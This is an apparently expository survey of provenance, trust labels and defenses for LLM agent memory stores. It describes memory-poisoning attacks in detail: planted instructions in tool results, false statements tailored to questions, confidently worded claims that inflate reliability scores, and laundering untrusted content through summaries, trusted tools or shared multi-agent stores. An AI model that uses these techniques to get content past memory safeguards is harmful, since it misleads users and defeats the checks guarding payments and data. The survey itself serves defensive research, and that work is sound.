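A memory entry can have a real origin and still be baseless, as happened in one run of 200 puzzles. GPT-5.4 updated its memory from both successful and failed attempts, and the failures were meant to help it remove bad lessons. Two of the five final entries described the same rule, about shifting strokes within letter-like shapes, which none of the puzzles used. Zhang and colleagues traced the rule to a fragment of code that recurred in failed attempts. The model had recorded a repeated mistake as a method, without noting that the attempts behind it had failed. The second entry could also be mistaken for independent confirmation of the first.

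Phrases that show how certain a lesson is can become uninformative even when rewriting preserves them. In the science tasks, every lesson had to use one of a few set phrases, such as "may be necessary" or "should be necessary". In one store, 14 of the 17 entries used "may be necessary". A hedge that appears in nearly every entry no longer helps a reader model tell a guess from a well-tested rule.

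### Training the consolidation step

Most of these experiments used general-purpose models that nobody had trained specifically to maintain a memory. Yang and colleagues did train one, in TrustMem. The usual training signal is whether the agent answers questions correctly at the end, which doesn't reveal which update dropped a fact. TrustMem therefore scores every update separately. A second language model checks whether the update kept the important new information, left valid old entries intact and added only supported content. It combines these checks into a score v between 0 and 1, which is part of the reward for each update:

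R = R_task + λ₁R_eff + λ₂R_act + λ₃R_type + λ₄v

Here R_task measures how well the final memory supports correct answers, and R_eff rewards a small store. R_act checks that the program can carry out the update, R_type checks that the content is specific, and the λ values set the weight of each part. During training, the model also proposes several updates for the same store and new text. If their scores differ enough, training makes the best one more likely relative to the worst.

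TrustMem made 40.1% fewer omissions, corrupted existing information 79.1% less often, and added unsupported content 50.0% less often than the best earlier system on each measure. On one collection of tests it averaged 66.3 points, while a model that received the full long texts averaged 58.8. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, raw records did better than consolidation, so whether consolidation helps seems to depend on the task and on how the writer model was trained.

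The scoring has two weaknesses for tracing origin. The checker accepts a statement if either the new text or the existing memory supports it, so an old error can count as evidence for a new entry. It also has no separate test for speakers, dates or hedges. If the checker doesn't treat "the salesman said" as important, the model can drop the phrase without penalty, and the reward for a small store encourages this.

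Zhang and colleagues recommend treating raw records as evidence and consolidating only selectively. They acknowledge this can't be a complete solution, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to apply to new combinations of problems. In their tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took about 250,000 tokens, so a million-token context window would fill after about 1,600 puzzles. A program can search the records instead of loading them all, but then it has to find the right ones. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in which a model repeatedly condenses older history while the program keeps the original messages beneath each summary.

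## How trust labels are assigned, combined and lost

A trust label is a mark on a memory entry that shows how far an agent may rely on it. It can give an agent about to make a payment a quicker check than the raw messages stored beneath a summary, which help only if someone goes back to read them. Models often give too little weight to a tag such as "unverified", so several systems have ordinary code check the label before the agent acts. How well this works depends on how entries get their labels and what happens to the labels when a model combines entries.

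### Labels from the channel

The simplest method is to label an entry by the channel on which it arrived, such as the user's keyboard, a company database or a web page. The program that saves the entry already has this information, so it doesn't need to interpret the text. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a monitor, a piece of software outside the language model, that records one of four origins when it saves an entry. The origin determines what the agent may do with it:

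| Origin | Example from the purchasing agent | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| User | A buyer types a delivery address | May determine a payment or another consequential action |
| Trusted tool | The firm's supplier register returns an account number | The same |
| Agent | The agent's own note about how an order went | May inform answers, but not determine such an action |
| Untrusted external | The salesman's email | May appear in answers with its origin shown, but not determine such an action |

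Other systems trust fewer channels. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) develops and tests Aegis, an open-source memory product that treats all tool output and anything written by another agent as untrusted. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a stricter system that trusts only what the user types or later approves. Even text the user pastes is untrusted, presumably because it could have come from anywhere.

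These labels are easy to assign because they don't require judging whether an entry is true, but this also means that a correct label doesn't show whether the entry is true. If a buyer mistypes an account number, the label "user" is still correct. The label "untrusted" is also correct for an entry from a web page, even if the page accurately reports that a supplier has closed a plant. In Kwon's tests, the false remark about Alice's promotion came from the user, so a system that trusts its user would have marked it as trusted. Jiang and colleagues define trust as "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

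### Scores from the wording

A program can instead infer trust from the text itself. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, does this in Nous, a memory system that stores probabilities instead of single facts. For John Smith's department, it might hold an 80% probability for service and 20% for sales. Each new statement changes these numbers according to its reliability r, which lies between 0 and 1. If there are only two possible values, the odds of the value in the statement are multiplied by

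r / (1 − r)

A statement with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds that its claim is true by nine, one with r = 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and one with r = 0.2 divides them by four.

In a simulation where every statement had the same reliability, Nous did slightly worse than a program that kept the latest value, with 67.1% correct against 73.5%. Singh therefore had a language model estimate each statement's reliability, r, from its wording. The model gave confident statements an average r of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. With these estimates, Nous found the current value every time in invented conversations with contradictory statements, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. However, Singh had written these conversations so that confident speakers were usually right. In a separate group of conversations, where the true statement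 was hedged and the false one confident, Nous was wrong every time.

Anyone who controls the wording can exploit this. When Singh phrased false statements as confirmed and verified facts, the scoring system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring system, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how released products would perform.

Karunanidhi provides evidence from Aegis, a released product that screens new entries with fixed rules and a language model. It caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in one test collection but rejected none of 360 plain false statements, such as a claim that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the correct number was 20. Such statements don't look suspicious, and a checker could reject one only if it had the correct information from another source.

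A stricter cutoff doesn't solve this. Louck had a language model score entries for malicious content and tried several cutoffs. At the strictest cutoff that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of the attacks got through. Any cutoff that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

Singh's remedy is to combine the two kinds of evidence:

r = min(provenance, content)

In this scheme, provenance is a ceiling that the channel sets on an entry's reliability, and content is a score based on the entry's wording. Hedging can lower the reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the ceiling. In a simulation, a channel with a ceiling of 0.2 delivered up to 50 false statements about a fact that four trusted statements had established. The false value never won under this scheme, but it always won when a program used only the wording, and ten false statements were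 enough to win a majority vote.

The formula for the odds helps explain this. At r = 0.2, each repetition makes the false claim less likely, because Nous treats a source with a reliability below 0.5 as more often wrong than right. This is a stronger assumption than ignoring the source, and it lowers accuracy when the source is correct. When true corrections arrived on a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The protection also failed for channels with a ceiling above about 0.55. Singh assigned all the ceilings by hand, so the tests don't show how hard it would be to choose them in practice.

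### The lowest label wins

When a model summarizes ten entries, the summary is a new entry that needs its own label. If the program assigns labels only by the channel an entry came through, the summary gets the agent's label, regardless of the sources the model used. A claim from a web page then becomes the agent's own note. The original entry keeps its label, but the summary that the agent will retrieve doesn't carry it.

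Singh simulated a similar loss, in which untrusted statements reached the store through a trusted tool. The false value won every time when the program gave the statements the tool's label, but never when they kept their original label.

The usual way to prevent this is to give a derived entry the lowest label among its inputs:

label(d) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

where d is the derived entry and x₁ to xₙ are the entries it was made from. Louck traces the principle to Kenneth Biba's work on computer security in 1977, and applies it to tools as well as summaries. The output of a trusted tool counts as trusted only if everything the agent passed to the tool was trusted. The monitor can't see what happens inside the tool, so it assumes that every input could have affected the output. The same caution suggests counting every entry in a summarizing model's prompt, including any that the model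 ignored.

This rule is safe but expensive. Suppose a share u of all entries is untrusted, and a summary draws on n entries chosen independently. The probability that the summary stays trusted is

P = (1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 0.05 and n = 20, this gives 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A higher-level summary that combines 20 such summaries depends on 400 original entries, and its chances are far worse:

| Untrusted entries | Summary of 5 entries | Summary of 20 entries | Summary of 20 summaries |
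|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% stay trusted | 82% | 2% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | practically none |

Real entries aren't independent, because untrusted ones tend to cluster by topic. For example, web research about one supplier mostly ends up in that supplier's profile. In the extreme case, untrusted entries would fill one summary in 20 and appear nowhere else, leaving 95% of summaries trusted. But higher-level summaries combine topics, so clustering may only delay the loss of trusted labels.

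Once nearly every entry is marked untrusted, the label is as uninformative as the phrase "may be necessary", which appeared in almost every lesson in the science tasks. The rule also discards useful detail. A profile based on 19 company records and one outside email gets the same label as one based on 20 outside emails.

### One trusted source or all of them

A program can avoid this loss of detail by keeping the label of every source. In Zep, a developer tags each raw record once, and a search can filter facts by the tags of the records behind them. A fact with two verified sources and one unverified source keeps both the "verified" and "unverified" tags, and the developer decides for each use whether one verified source is enough.

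Zep argues that the choice should depend on which mistake is worse, and compares a patient's allergy with consent to a procedure. If the agent overlooks a real allergy, the patient may be harmed, while a false alarm may only mean using a different drug. One verified source is therefore enough to label the allergy verified, and Zep adds that even an unverified remark by the patient should block the prescription. With consent, the worse mistake is proceeding without it, so the agent should act only when every source is verified. If each fact had both verified and unverified sources, the lowest-label rule would label both facts unverified, which is right for the consent record but could hide the allergy from a search limited to verified facts.

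A filter that accepts an entry when any of its sources is verified makes sense only if each source supports the whole fact by itself. The earlier entry about pump shipments in August needed both of its sources, the email about the move to Leeds and the note about the plant closing. If only the note is verified, the filter still accepts the entry, which also depends on the unverified email. The tags alone don't show whether two sources confirm the same fact or supply different parts of it.

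### How a label can rise again

Suppose the supplier emails the purchasing firm a new account number. The email is untrusted, and so is every note the agent makes from it. The firm still has to pay the supplier, so it needs a way to raise the new number's trust label.

Louck allows the payment if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, such as the firm's supplier register and the bank. Further emails with the same number do not count as confirmation. To be independent, the sources must have separate identities, belong to different administrative domains and not draw on the same underlying data. If too few sources are available, the user can approve the payment. This approval covers one tool, one account and one amount, and expires when the agent uses it.

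Louck tested these requirements on three models by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one source. When the attacker controlled two that shared an upstream source, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor only counted confirmations, and none did if it also checked for a shared domain. When the two sources were independent, 67% of attacks succeeded again, but none did if the monitor required a third confirmation.

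Jiang and colleagues base PerMIT on the user's approval of exact text. The model that plans the work never receives the text of untrusted entries, only handles that refer to them. A separate reader model with no access to tools searches the entries. When the planning model uses a handle for the account number in a payment, the program looks up the text and shows the user the exact number, its source and the tool that will receive it. If the user approves, the program creates a trusted copy of the number for use with that tool. The original entry and any summaries made from it stay untrusted.

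PerMIT comes with two theorems. One guarantees that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it for that tool. The other guarantees that untrusted content can influence the planning model only through what the approval screen has displayed. Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs for the single-user case with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proofs don't establish that the user was right to approve something.

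An approval in PerMIT is also reusable, and it doesn't depend on the task, the date or the other values in the same request. If a user approves a payment of $500 to one account and a payment of $40,000 to another, the agent could later combine the first account with the second amount without asking. Louck's single-use approval would prevent this, but the agent would have to ask the user more often.

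A language model can also make these approval decisions. In tests with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark where content planted in one session takes effect in a later one, no attack succeeded when a model checked the values. Even when the program approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection appears to come from hiding untrusted text from the planning model. The benchmark was also easy for some models. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without any defense, while 80% succeeded against Kimi K2.5 with an ordinary search-based memory.

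Legitimate work suffered more from these automated checks. Models that checked their own requests wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of harmless values, and two small Qwen models rejected 5% to 34%. Kimi scored 89.7 on ordinary memory tasks when every decision was correct, but 50.3 when one of the Qwen models made the decisions. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how long people would take to make these decisions. Someone who has to approve many short strings a day may stop reading them.

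### What Louck proved

Louck's main concern is memory poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful content in a memory store so that an agent acts on it in a later session. This also happens outside research. Microsoft (2026) describes a growing number of companies that use it to promote themselves, and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies over 60 days. These figures don't measure how often the attempts changed an assistant's recommendations.

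Louck calls a defense malleable if rewriting or repeating an entry can increase its authority without the consent of anyone trusted. This can happen when the agent summarizes untrusted content, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several untrusted entries seem to confirm one another. A secure system must never let an untrusted entry determine a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the action. Three theorems describe what this requires:

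- A defense is insufficient if it relies on an entry's wording, or on a lineage link that rewriting can break. An agent can save an untrusted entry, paraphrase it and then act on the paraphrase.
- The system must bind each entry to its origin when saving it. Without this step, a forbidden action becomes possible.
- Fixed origin labels are sufficient if only independent confirmation or the user's approval can raise them.

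Louck established these results with a program that examined every possible state of a small model, with three entries, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. For the third theorem, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule. Louck also checked that no single step could lead from a secure state to an insecure one, which suggests that the result extends to larger systems. However, Louck argued by hand that the number of entries makes no difference, and that argument has not yet been machine-checked.

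The second theorem shows that Louck's design fails without origin labels, but it doesn't rule out another design that works without them. The first theorem applies only to malleable links, meaning those that rewriting can break. If code carries the origin through every rewrite, the link is no longer malleable, and Louck would count the system as a version of the same design.

All of this assumes that the monitor records every origin correctly. If an attacker takes over the firm's supplier register, a false account number arrives with a trusted label. Louck requires a second source for this reason.

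The accompanying benchmark tested five defenses on eight models, with tasks from fields such as payroll, travel and healthcare. "Laundered attacks" in the table are those that disguised the content's origin in one of the three ways above:

| Defense | Successful direct attacks | Successful laundered attacks | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions carried out automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
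| Score from the wording | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% for Louck's system follows almost directly from its design, because code refuses the action whenever the label is too low and it hardly matters which model made the request. The results for the other defenses also depend on how Louck simplified them. For example, the rule for lineage links approved an action whenever the origin was unclear, and the rule for a single session treated everything in memory as clean. Jiang and colleagues point out that this last rule's failures don't show that every system of its kind would fail.

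Louck addressed part of this objection with a stricter version of the lineage rule, which blocked every action whose origin was unclear, including legitimate ones. On three models, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time.

All five defenses in the main benchmark allowed legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed, which is what Louck means by full utility. With origin labels, however, an action based only on an outside email always requires the user's approval. Louck didn't measure how often two independent trusted sources are available, so we don't know how often this would happen in practice. In a related test, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77% when labels could no longer be raised.

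Louck also ran the monitor with Mem0, which rewrites the entries it stores. The monitor kept the labels in its own log, where Mem0 couldn't change them. Across six models, planted content led to a harmful action in 50% of runs without the monitor and in none with it. With or without the monitor, the agents carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The test was small, but it supports storing labels where no language model can rewrite them.

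### Correct labels and wrong answers

Louck's labels restrict only consequential actions, so an untrusted entry can still affect what the agent tells the user. Louck acknowledges that this effect remained strong under every defense tested, and Karunanidhi shows how much damage it can do.

The study used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language and reused the question's key words. The program correctly labeled all 360 exchanges as untrusted, and they made up 1.2% of the store, but they still reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

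Aegis uses the label when it ranks entries for retrieval. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where wₛ and wₜ are the weights, and trust is 0 for an untrusted entry and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry outranks one of these conversations if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the released product's weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, the threshold is 0.175. The false statements' advantage over the real evidence was 0.32, which exceeded this, so the label made almost no difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the threshold to 0.544.

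Karunanidhi tested the new weights on two further stores. In one, about a fifth of the entries were harmless but untrusted, in addition to the false statements. The other had no false statements, but the true answers had arrived on an untrusted channel. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Content of the store | Labels not used | Trust weight 0.15 | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
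| False statements added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False statements and many harmless untrusted entries | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| True answers untrusted, no false statements | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is optimistic because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so pushing them down the ranking also removed distractions. In the last row, the search retrieved no entries with the right answer. The agent nearly always replied that it didn't know, which is safer than inventing something but makes the memory almost useless for those questions.

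The higher weight kept out true statements more effectively than false ones. In the first row, false statements still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries, or about 1.3 of the 15 for each question. In the last row, no true answers were retrieved. This is probably because the false statements had been written to match the questions and the true ones hadn't, so the false ones were more likely to be retrieved despite the penalty.

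Karunanidhi concludes that no single weight can solve the problem, and suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries may be untrusted. This would keep false statements from dominating the results without excluding every untrusted entry. Nobody has tested such a limit in this setting, and all the measurements come from one product with one reader model. The last store is also an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so if 10% of the answers came from untrusted channels, the agent would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

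Louck's monitor wouldn't have prevented these wrong answers, because answering a question isn't a consequential action. Karunanidhi's ranking assumes that nobody can raise a label without permission, but Louck shows ways to do so. Karunanidhi therefore regards a quota and fixed origin labels as complementary.

Even with the two together, untrusted data can get a trusted label when the user repeats it. Suppose the agent mentions the account number from the supplier's email in an answer, and the buyer types it into a payment request. The number now arrives on the user's channel and gets a trusted label. The label is correct that the number came from the buyer, but no one has checked whether the account belongs to the supplier.

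## Stores that many agents write to

So far, the purchasing agent has mostly been the only agent using its memory store. Suppose the firm now divides the work among three agents that all write to the same store: one reads email and websites, one plans orders, and one writes reports for managers. Researchers have rarely tested this arrangement. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GateMem* that most benchmarks of agent memory assume a single user, although an assistant in a hospital, workplace or household may serve many people from one store.

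### What a second writer changes

When a store has three writers, a note such as "I have confirmed the price" is of little use unless it names its author. "Author" could mean the agent that wrote the entry, the buyer it was working for, or the salesman whose words it recorded. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared stores, gives each entry an owner agent and separate references to its source and to any earlier entries it is based on.

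A second writer can also remove a qualification that the first had good reason to include:

| Date | Writer | Entry after the write |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Email agent | "The Leeds plant may close in August, according to one trade website." |
| 9 June | Planning agent | "The Leeds plant will close in August. Order pumps by mid-July." |

The planning agent had learned nothing new about the plant, but it needed a definite date to plan around. If the entry has only one author field and one date, it now looks like something the planning agent found out itself on 9 June. The email agent has no memory outside the store, so it can't correct the entry, and its next search returns the firmer version.

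Some software makes such overwriting a routine step. CrewAI is a framework for building teams of agents. According to its documentation, *Memory*, a language model decides whether to keep, update or delete an existing entry when a new text's similarity to it is above 0.85. In Kwon's tests, a claim with "probably" had a similarity of 0.91 to the same claim without it. If CrewAI's encoder gives similar scores, a cautious entry and a confident one on the same subject would usually trigger this step, and the model would choose which wording to keep.

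Agents can also fill a store with their own output. After each task, CrewAI extracts facts from the result and saves them automatically. If an agent summarizes a document from the store, the next search may return both the document and the summary, which can look like two sources that agree. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) proposes a graph of which entries came from which, partly to detect this kind of repetition. Author names alone wouldn't reveal it, since the document and the summary have different authors.

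### When the logs point to the wrong cause

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one document in a shared store is false. Their first agent looked up company policies, the second summarized the obligations in them, and the third wrote a report. All three shared a vector database of 90 ordinary documents, with no record of where any of them came from. Between sessions, the program saved the agents' outputs in the same database.

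The researchers then added a false policy document that led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports, which the real rules forbade. They tested 70 of these documents, 50 on finance and 20 on health records. With gpt-oss-20b, the main model, a false document raised the share of outputs containing the forbidden identifier by 69 percentage points on average. With four other models, the rise was 51 to 64 points. These averages exclude five documents that made no difference because gpt-oss-20b already included the identifiers without them.

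A longer test followed 14 of the most effective documents over 20 sessions. The share of outputs that obeyed the rule fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and then stayed about the same. Since the false policy was in the store from the beginning, this further fall probably came from the agents' own outputs accumulating beside it. In stores without a false policy, obedience rose slightly.

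Ahad and colleagues then used three automated methods to look for the cause of 64 failures in their session logs. The false document had caused all 64.

| How the method reads the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Answered "ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By repeatedly halving it | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the system attributed the fault to the model in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. An investigator who got the answer "ambiguous" would have some reason to inspect the store. Ahad and colleagues expect a firm to retrain its model anyway, which wouldn't help, because the false policy would still be in the database.

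In 59 of the 65 cases where the false policy had an effect, gpt-oss-20b cited it as an authority in its reasoning, which the model writes out separately from its answer. Someone who read the reasoning would know which document to check, but the store had no record of who had uploaded it or whether anyone had approved it.

The paper includes a theorem that any series of logs from an agent with a poisoned store could also have come from a faulty model with a clean store. This limits what investigators can learn from the model and its behavior, but they can still compare the store with a list of the firm's approved policies.

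Several of the numbers need caution. A language model judged that 88% of outputs contained the forbidden identifier, while a search for the identifier's literal name found it in only 19%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming it, but the results then depend heavily on the model's judgment. According to the abstract, four safety filters detected nothing, but in the detailed results two of them flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports. The paper also describes 31 organizations as caught in a cycle of useless retraining, but these appear to be the 31 companies that, according to Microsoft's report on memory poisoning, were planting content to promote themselves.

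The proposed fix saves the label "external" in the database with every uploaded document. Code then strips documents with that label of any instructions about which fields to include. An earlier system, FIDES, tracked such labels only within a session and lost them in 101 of 110 cases when a document reached the next session through the store. With the label saved in the database, 107 of 110 attacks failed. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that a summary of the false policy would still be labeled "internal", a gap that the lowest-label rule would close.

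### What common frameworks record by default

Ahad and colleagues claim that their store reflects the default settings of LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, with no origin label, no source metadata and no integrity check. The documentation supports most of this for the first two frameworks, but less of it for CrewAI:

| Framework | What the program saves with an entry | Where a developer can add its origin |
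|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Key, path, times of creation and last update | In the path or the stored data |
| AutoGen | Type of content | In a metadata field, empty by default |
| CrewAI | Times, path, categories and importance | In an optional source tag |

The LangGraph row is based on *Item*, a reference page from LangChain, which develops the framework, and the AutoGen row is based on Microsoft's *autogen_core.memory*. Neither format has a dedicated field for an author or a source. LangGraph's update time would show that the Leeds entry changed on 9 June, but not who changed it or what it contained before.

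In CrewAI, agents on a team share one memory unless the developer separates them. The source tag can hold a value such as "agent:debugger", and a search can filter by it. *CrewAI Memory*, an outside review of the code last checked in May 2026, found that CrewAI stores automatically extracted facts under a path that includes the agent's role. The path can therefore show which agent produced a fact even if nobody fills in the tag. But CrewAI doesn't keep the text the model extracted the fact from, or a link to it, so an investigator could trace the fact only as far as the agent that reported it.

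The claim is therefore too strong about authors in CrewAI but largely right about documents. The experiment kept its documents in ChromaDB, a separate database that already had room for metadata. The repair stored its labels there, so the original setup lacked them only because nobody had written code to add them.

### Entries that persist and content that spreads

By the time anyone finds the false policy, agents may have saved its content elsewhere, so deleting it may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a single agent that worked through 3 to 35 tasks in a row. They planted an instruction in one tool result during the first task. After each task, the memory system stored a record of the work in its usual way. A language model then judged which entries and later search results contained all or part of the instruction.

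Planted content persists if a later search returns an entry from the session in which the agent first encountered it. It propagates if the search returns an entry that the system wrote or rewrote afterward. For example, an agent might follow the instruction and then store an account of what it did. One search can return both kinds of entry, so the last three columns of this table add up to 100%:

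| Memory system | Later tasks in which the content came back | Original entries only | Original and later entries | Later entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Memora | 86% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Letta | 65% | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 82% | 13% | 5% |

If someone had deleted the original entries just before these searches, 18–40% of the searches that returned the content would still have returned it, depending on the system. When the researchers adapted the instruction to each system, the share rose to 37–63%.

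The cases in the last column are the hardest to trace. An investigator who starts from what the agent saw finds only an entry that the agent wrote during ordinary work, with a correct author and date. Without a lineage link, the investigator can't trace that entry back to the tool result. Such cases were fairly rare, and the original was still among the search results at least 92% of the time. But when the original appears beside several later entries with the same content, the investigator needs dates or links to tell which came first. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent may also mistake such repetition for an established practice.

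These rates could be higher in a shared store. The benchmark left retrieved text out of each new record, so old entries couldn't go straight back into the store, and it had no other agents to pick up the content. But a busy store also has more entries competing for retrieval, which could lower the rates. In a test with mixed tasks and about 50 earlier conversations in memory, the agent retrieved the planted content in 5% to 44% of later tasks and followed it in at most 5%.

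Memora can supply the original session behind a stored fact, and in one run this unexpectedly brought back a planted instruction. The search returned 12 facts, none of which was the planted entry, but the program then added seven linked sessions, one of which contained the instruction. Graphiti also keeps the original sessions, but in these tests its search returned only the extracted facts. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the instruction was in the store word for word but not in the search results. A designer can therefore keep raw records for investigators without always showing them to the agent.

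### Fixed fields, edit chains and scores for writers

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, attach four fields to every entry that nobody can change later: its time of creation, the user who contributed it, the agents involved, and the resources they accessed, such as a database or a tool. Their main purpose is to control who can read what. When agent a works for user u at time t, it can read an entry m only if

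agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The user must be allowed to use every agent that contributed to the entry, and the agent reading the entry must have access to every resource used to write it. Suppose the planning agent used the firm's mailbox and its price list to write an entry. If the reporting agent loses access to the price list, it can no longer read that entry, even if the entry doesn't mention a price.

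The same fields help with tracing, because they record the planning agent and the mailbox regardless of how a model words the entry. But they identify only whole resources, such as a mailbox that may hold thousands of emails. *Mesh Memory Protocol* compares eight memory systems with its own proposal and ranks this one closest, but notes that this system's fields form an audit trail and not a graph of derivations. *MAP-Graph*'s references to parent entries would let a program check whether anyone has since withdrawn an entry that the current one depends on.

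Fixed fields work best if the entry's text doesn't change either. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) handles edits with a chain that records when each change to an entry was made and which agent made it. Three further fields hold the entry's creator, the interface it used, and its trust score at the time. For the Leeds entry, the chain would show that the planning agent made a change on 9 June, but it wouldn't show that "may" became "will" unless it also contains the earlier wording.

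The trust score belongs to the writer and changes with its behavior:

t′ = t + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here t is the current score, n is the number of signals the program has already counted for the agent, and δ is the size of the new signal. A new agent starts at 1, and the program stops an agent from writing or deleting if its score falls below 0.3. A write that contradicts other entries has a δ of −0.02, so the program blocks a new agent after about 42 contradictory writes. It blocks an agent that already has 100 good signals after about 84, if the agent's score can't rise above 1.

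Bhardwaj's tests used a different formula, in which agents start at 0.67, so the tests don't show how well this one works. In these simulations, an agent that wrote false entries from the start ended with a score of 0.05, while honest agents ended at about 0.95. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations, wrote false entries for the next 100 and ended at 0.25. Since that score is only slightly below the threshold, most of the agent's false entries had probably reached the store before the program would have blocked it.

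Scoring writers also assumes that the writer is at fault. In the experiment by Ahad and colleagues, the agents were following the false policy they had retrieved from the store. Flagging their reports would lower their scores but, like retraining the model, would leave the policy in the store.

Another approach is to control what enters the shared store. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents submit candidate memories, and that a person or an agreed procedure decides which become shared. The store also records disagreements, rejections and revisions. Under this rule, the planning agent's firmer sentence would be only a proposal, and the word "may" would remain until someone had evidence for removing it. The paper presents this as a design hypothesis. A firm with thousands of entries a day would have to choose which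 ones to review.

### What a version history shows

In a model-written wiki that keeps its sources in separate files, agents can read the sources but write only to the wiki pages, so their summaries don't get mixed in with the sources. A developer can enforce a similar rule within CrewAI's own store by giving an agent read-only access to one branch, such as company knowledge.

Commonplace, the project behind the review *CrewAI Memory*, is a knowledge base of this kind. It stores copies of its sources, cites them in its pages and links each review of a page to the version that the reviewer saw. It records successive versions of its files with Git, a version-control program. *CrewAI Memory* rates this as easier to audit than CrewAI's memory, but it is comparing CrewAI with its own project and gives no measurements.

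Each saved version in Git has a date, an author's name, a short message and the exact text. If the purchasing firm kept its supplier pages in Git, comparing two versions would show that on 31 March an agent replaced "will probably slip" with "slipped". A person could then restore the old sentence or check the stored copy of the salesman's email. Someone could still upload a false policy even if sources were kept in their own folder, but Git would show when it was uploaded and under which name.

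Git's history doesn't show what the model had read before it changed a sentence, or which model and instructions produced the change, unless the program puts these details in the commit message. Git takes the author's name from a setting on the computer, so three agents that share one setting appear as a single author. Git can list who last changed each line, but if an agent only reformats a sentence, Git lists that agent instead of the one that wrote it. If a model rephrases a whole page, the comparison marks nearly every line as changed, and a reviewer can easily miss that the model removed a "probably".

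Git also doesn't record who opens a file. The firm could find out what the supplier's page contained in October, but it would need a separate log to learn whether the agent had read that page before dropping the supplier.

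## Designs that keep the record of origin

A version history shows how a supplier's page changed, but not which other entries depend on a sentence that turns out to be wrong. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that tracks such dependencies. It stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

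In Doyle's design, a separate problem solver draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system records what each one follows from. It marks every belief as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). Suppose the purchasing agent holds three beliefs, and the supplier then moves pump assembly out of Leeds:

| Belief | Reason | Status before | Status after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The supplier assembles its pumps in Leeds | Email of 4 May | In | Out |
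| B: The Leeds plant closes for the first half of August | Call notes of 6 May | In | In |
| C: The supplier can't ship pumps in early August | A and B together | In | Out |

When the firm withdraws A, the system finds no other reason for C and marks it as out too. B doesn't depend on A, so it stays. Marking C as out means only that the agent no longer has a reason to think pumps won't ship in August, not that they will.

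de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, replaced the in-or-out mark with a label that lists every set of basic assumptions under which a belief holds. If a shipping notice, N, also says that no pumps will ship in early August, the label of C is

L(C) = {{A, B}, {N}}

C holds as long as at least one set in L(C) has no member in common with D, the set of withdrawn assumptions. Withdrawing A breaks {A, B} but leaves {N}, so C still holds. The program only has to compare sets and doesn't repeat any reasoning.

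Labels also let contradictory assumptions stay in the store together, whereas Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer needed this to find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that each component worked and looked for assumptions that conflicted with the measurements. But labels can grow quickly. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each premise has two independent sources, the conclusion's label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

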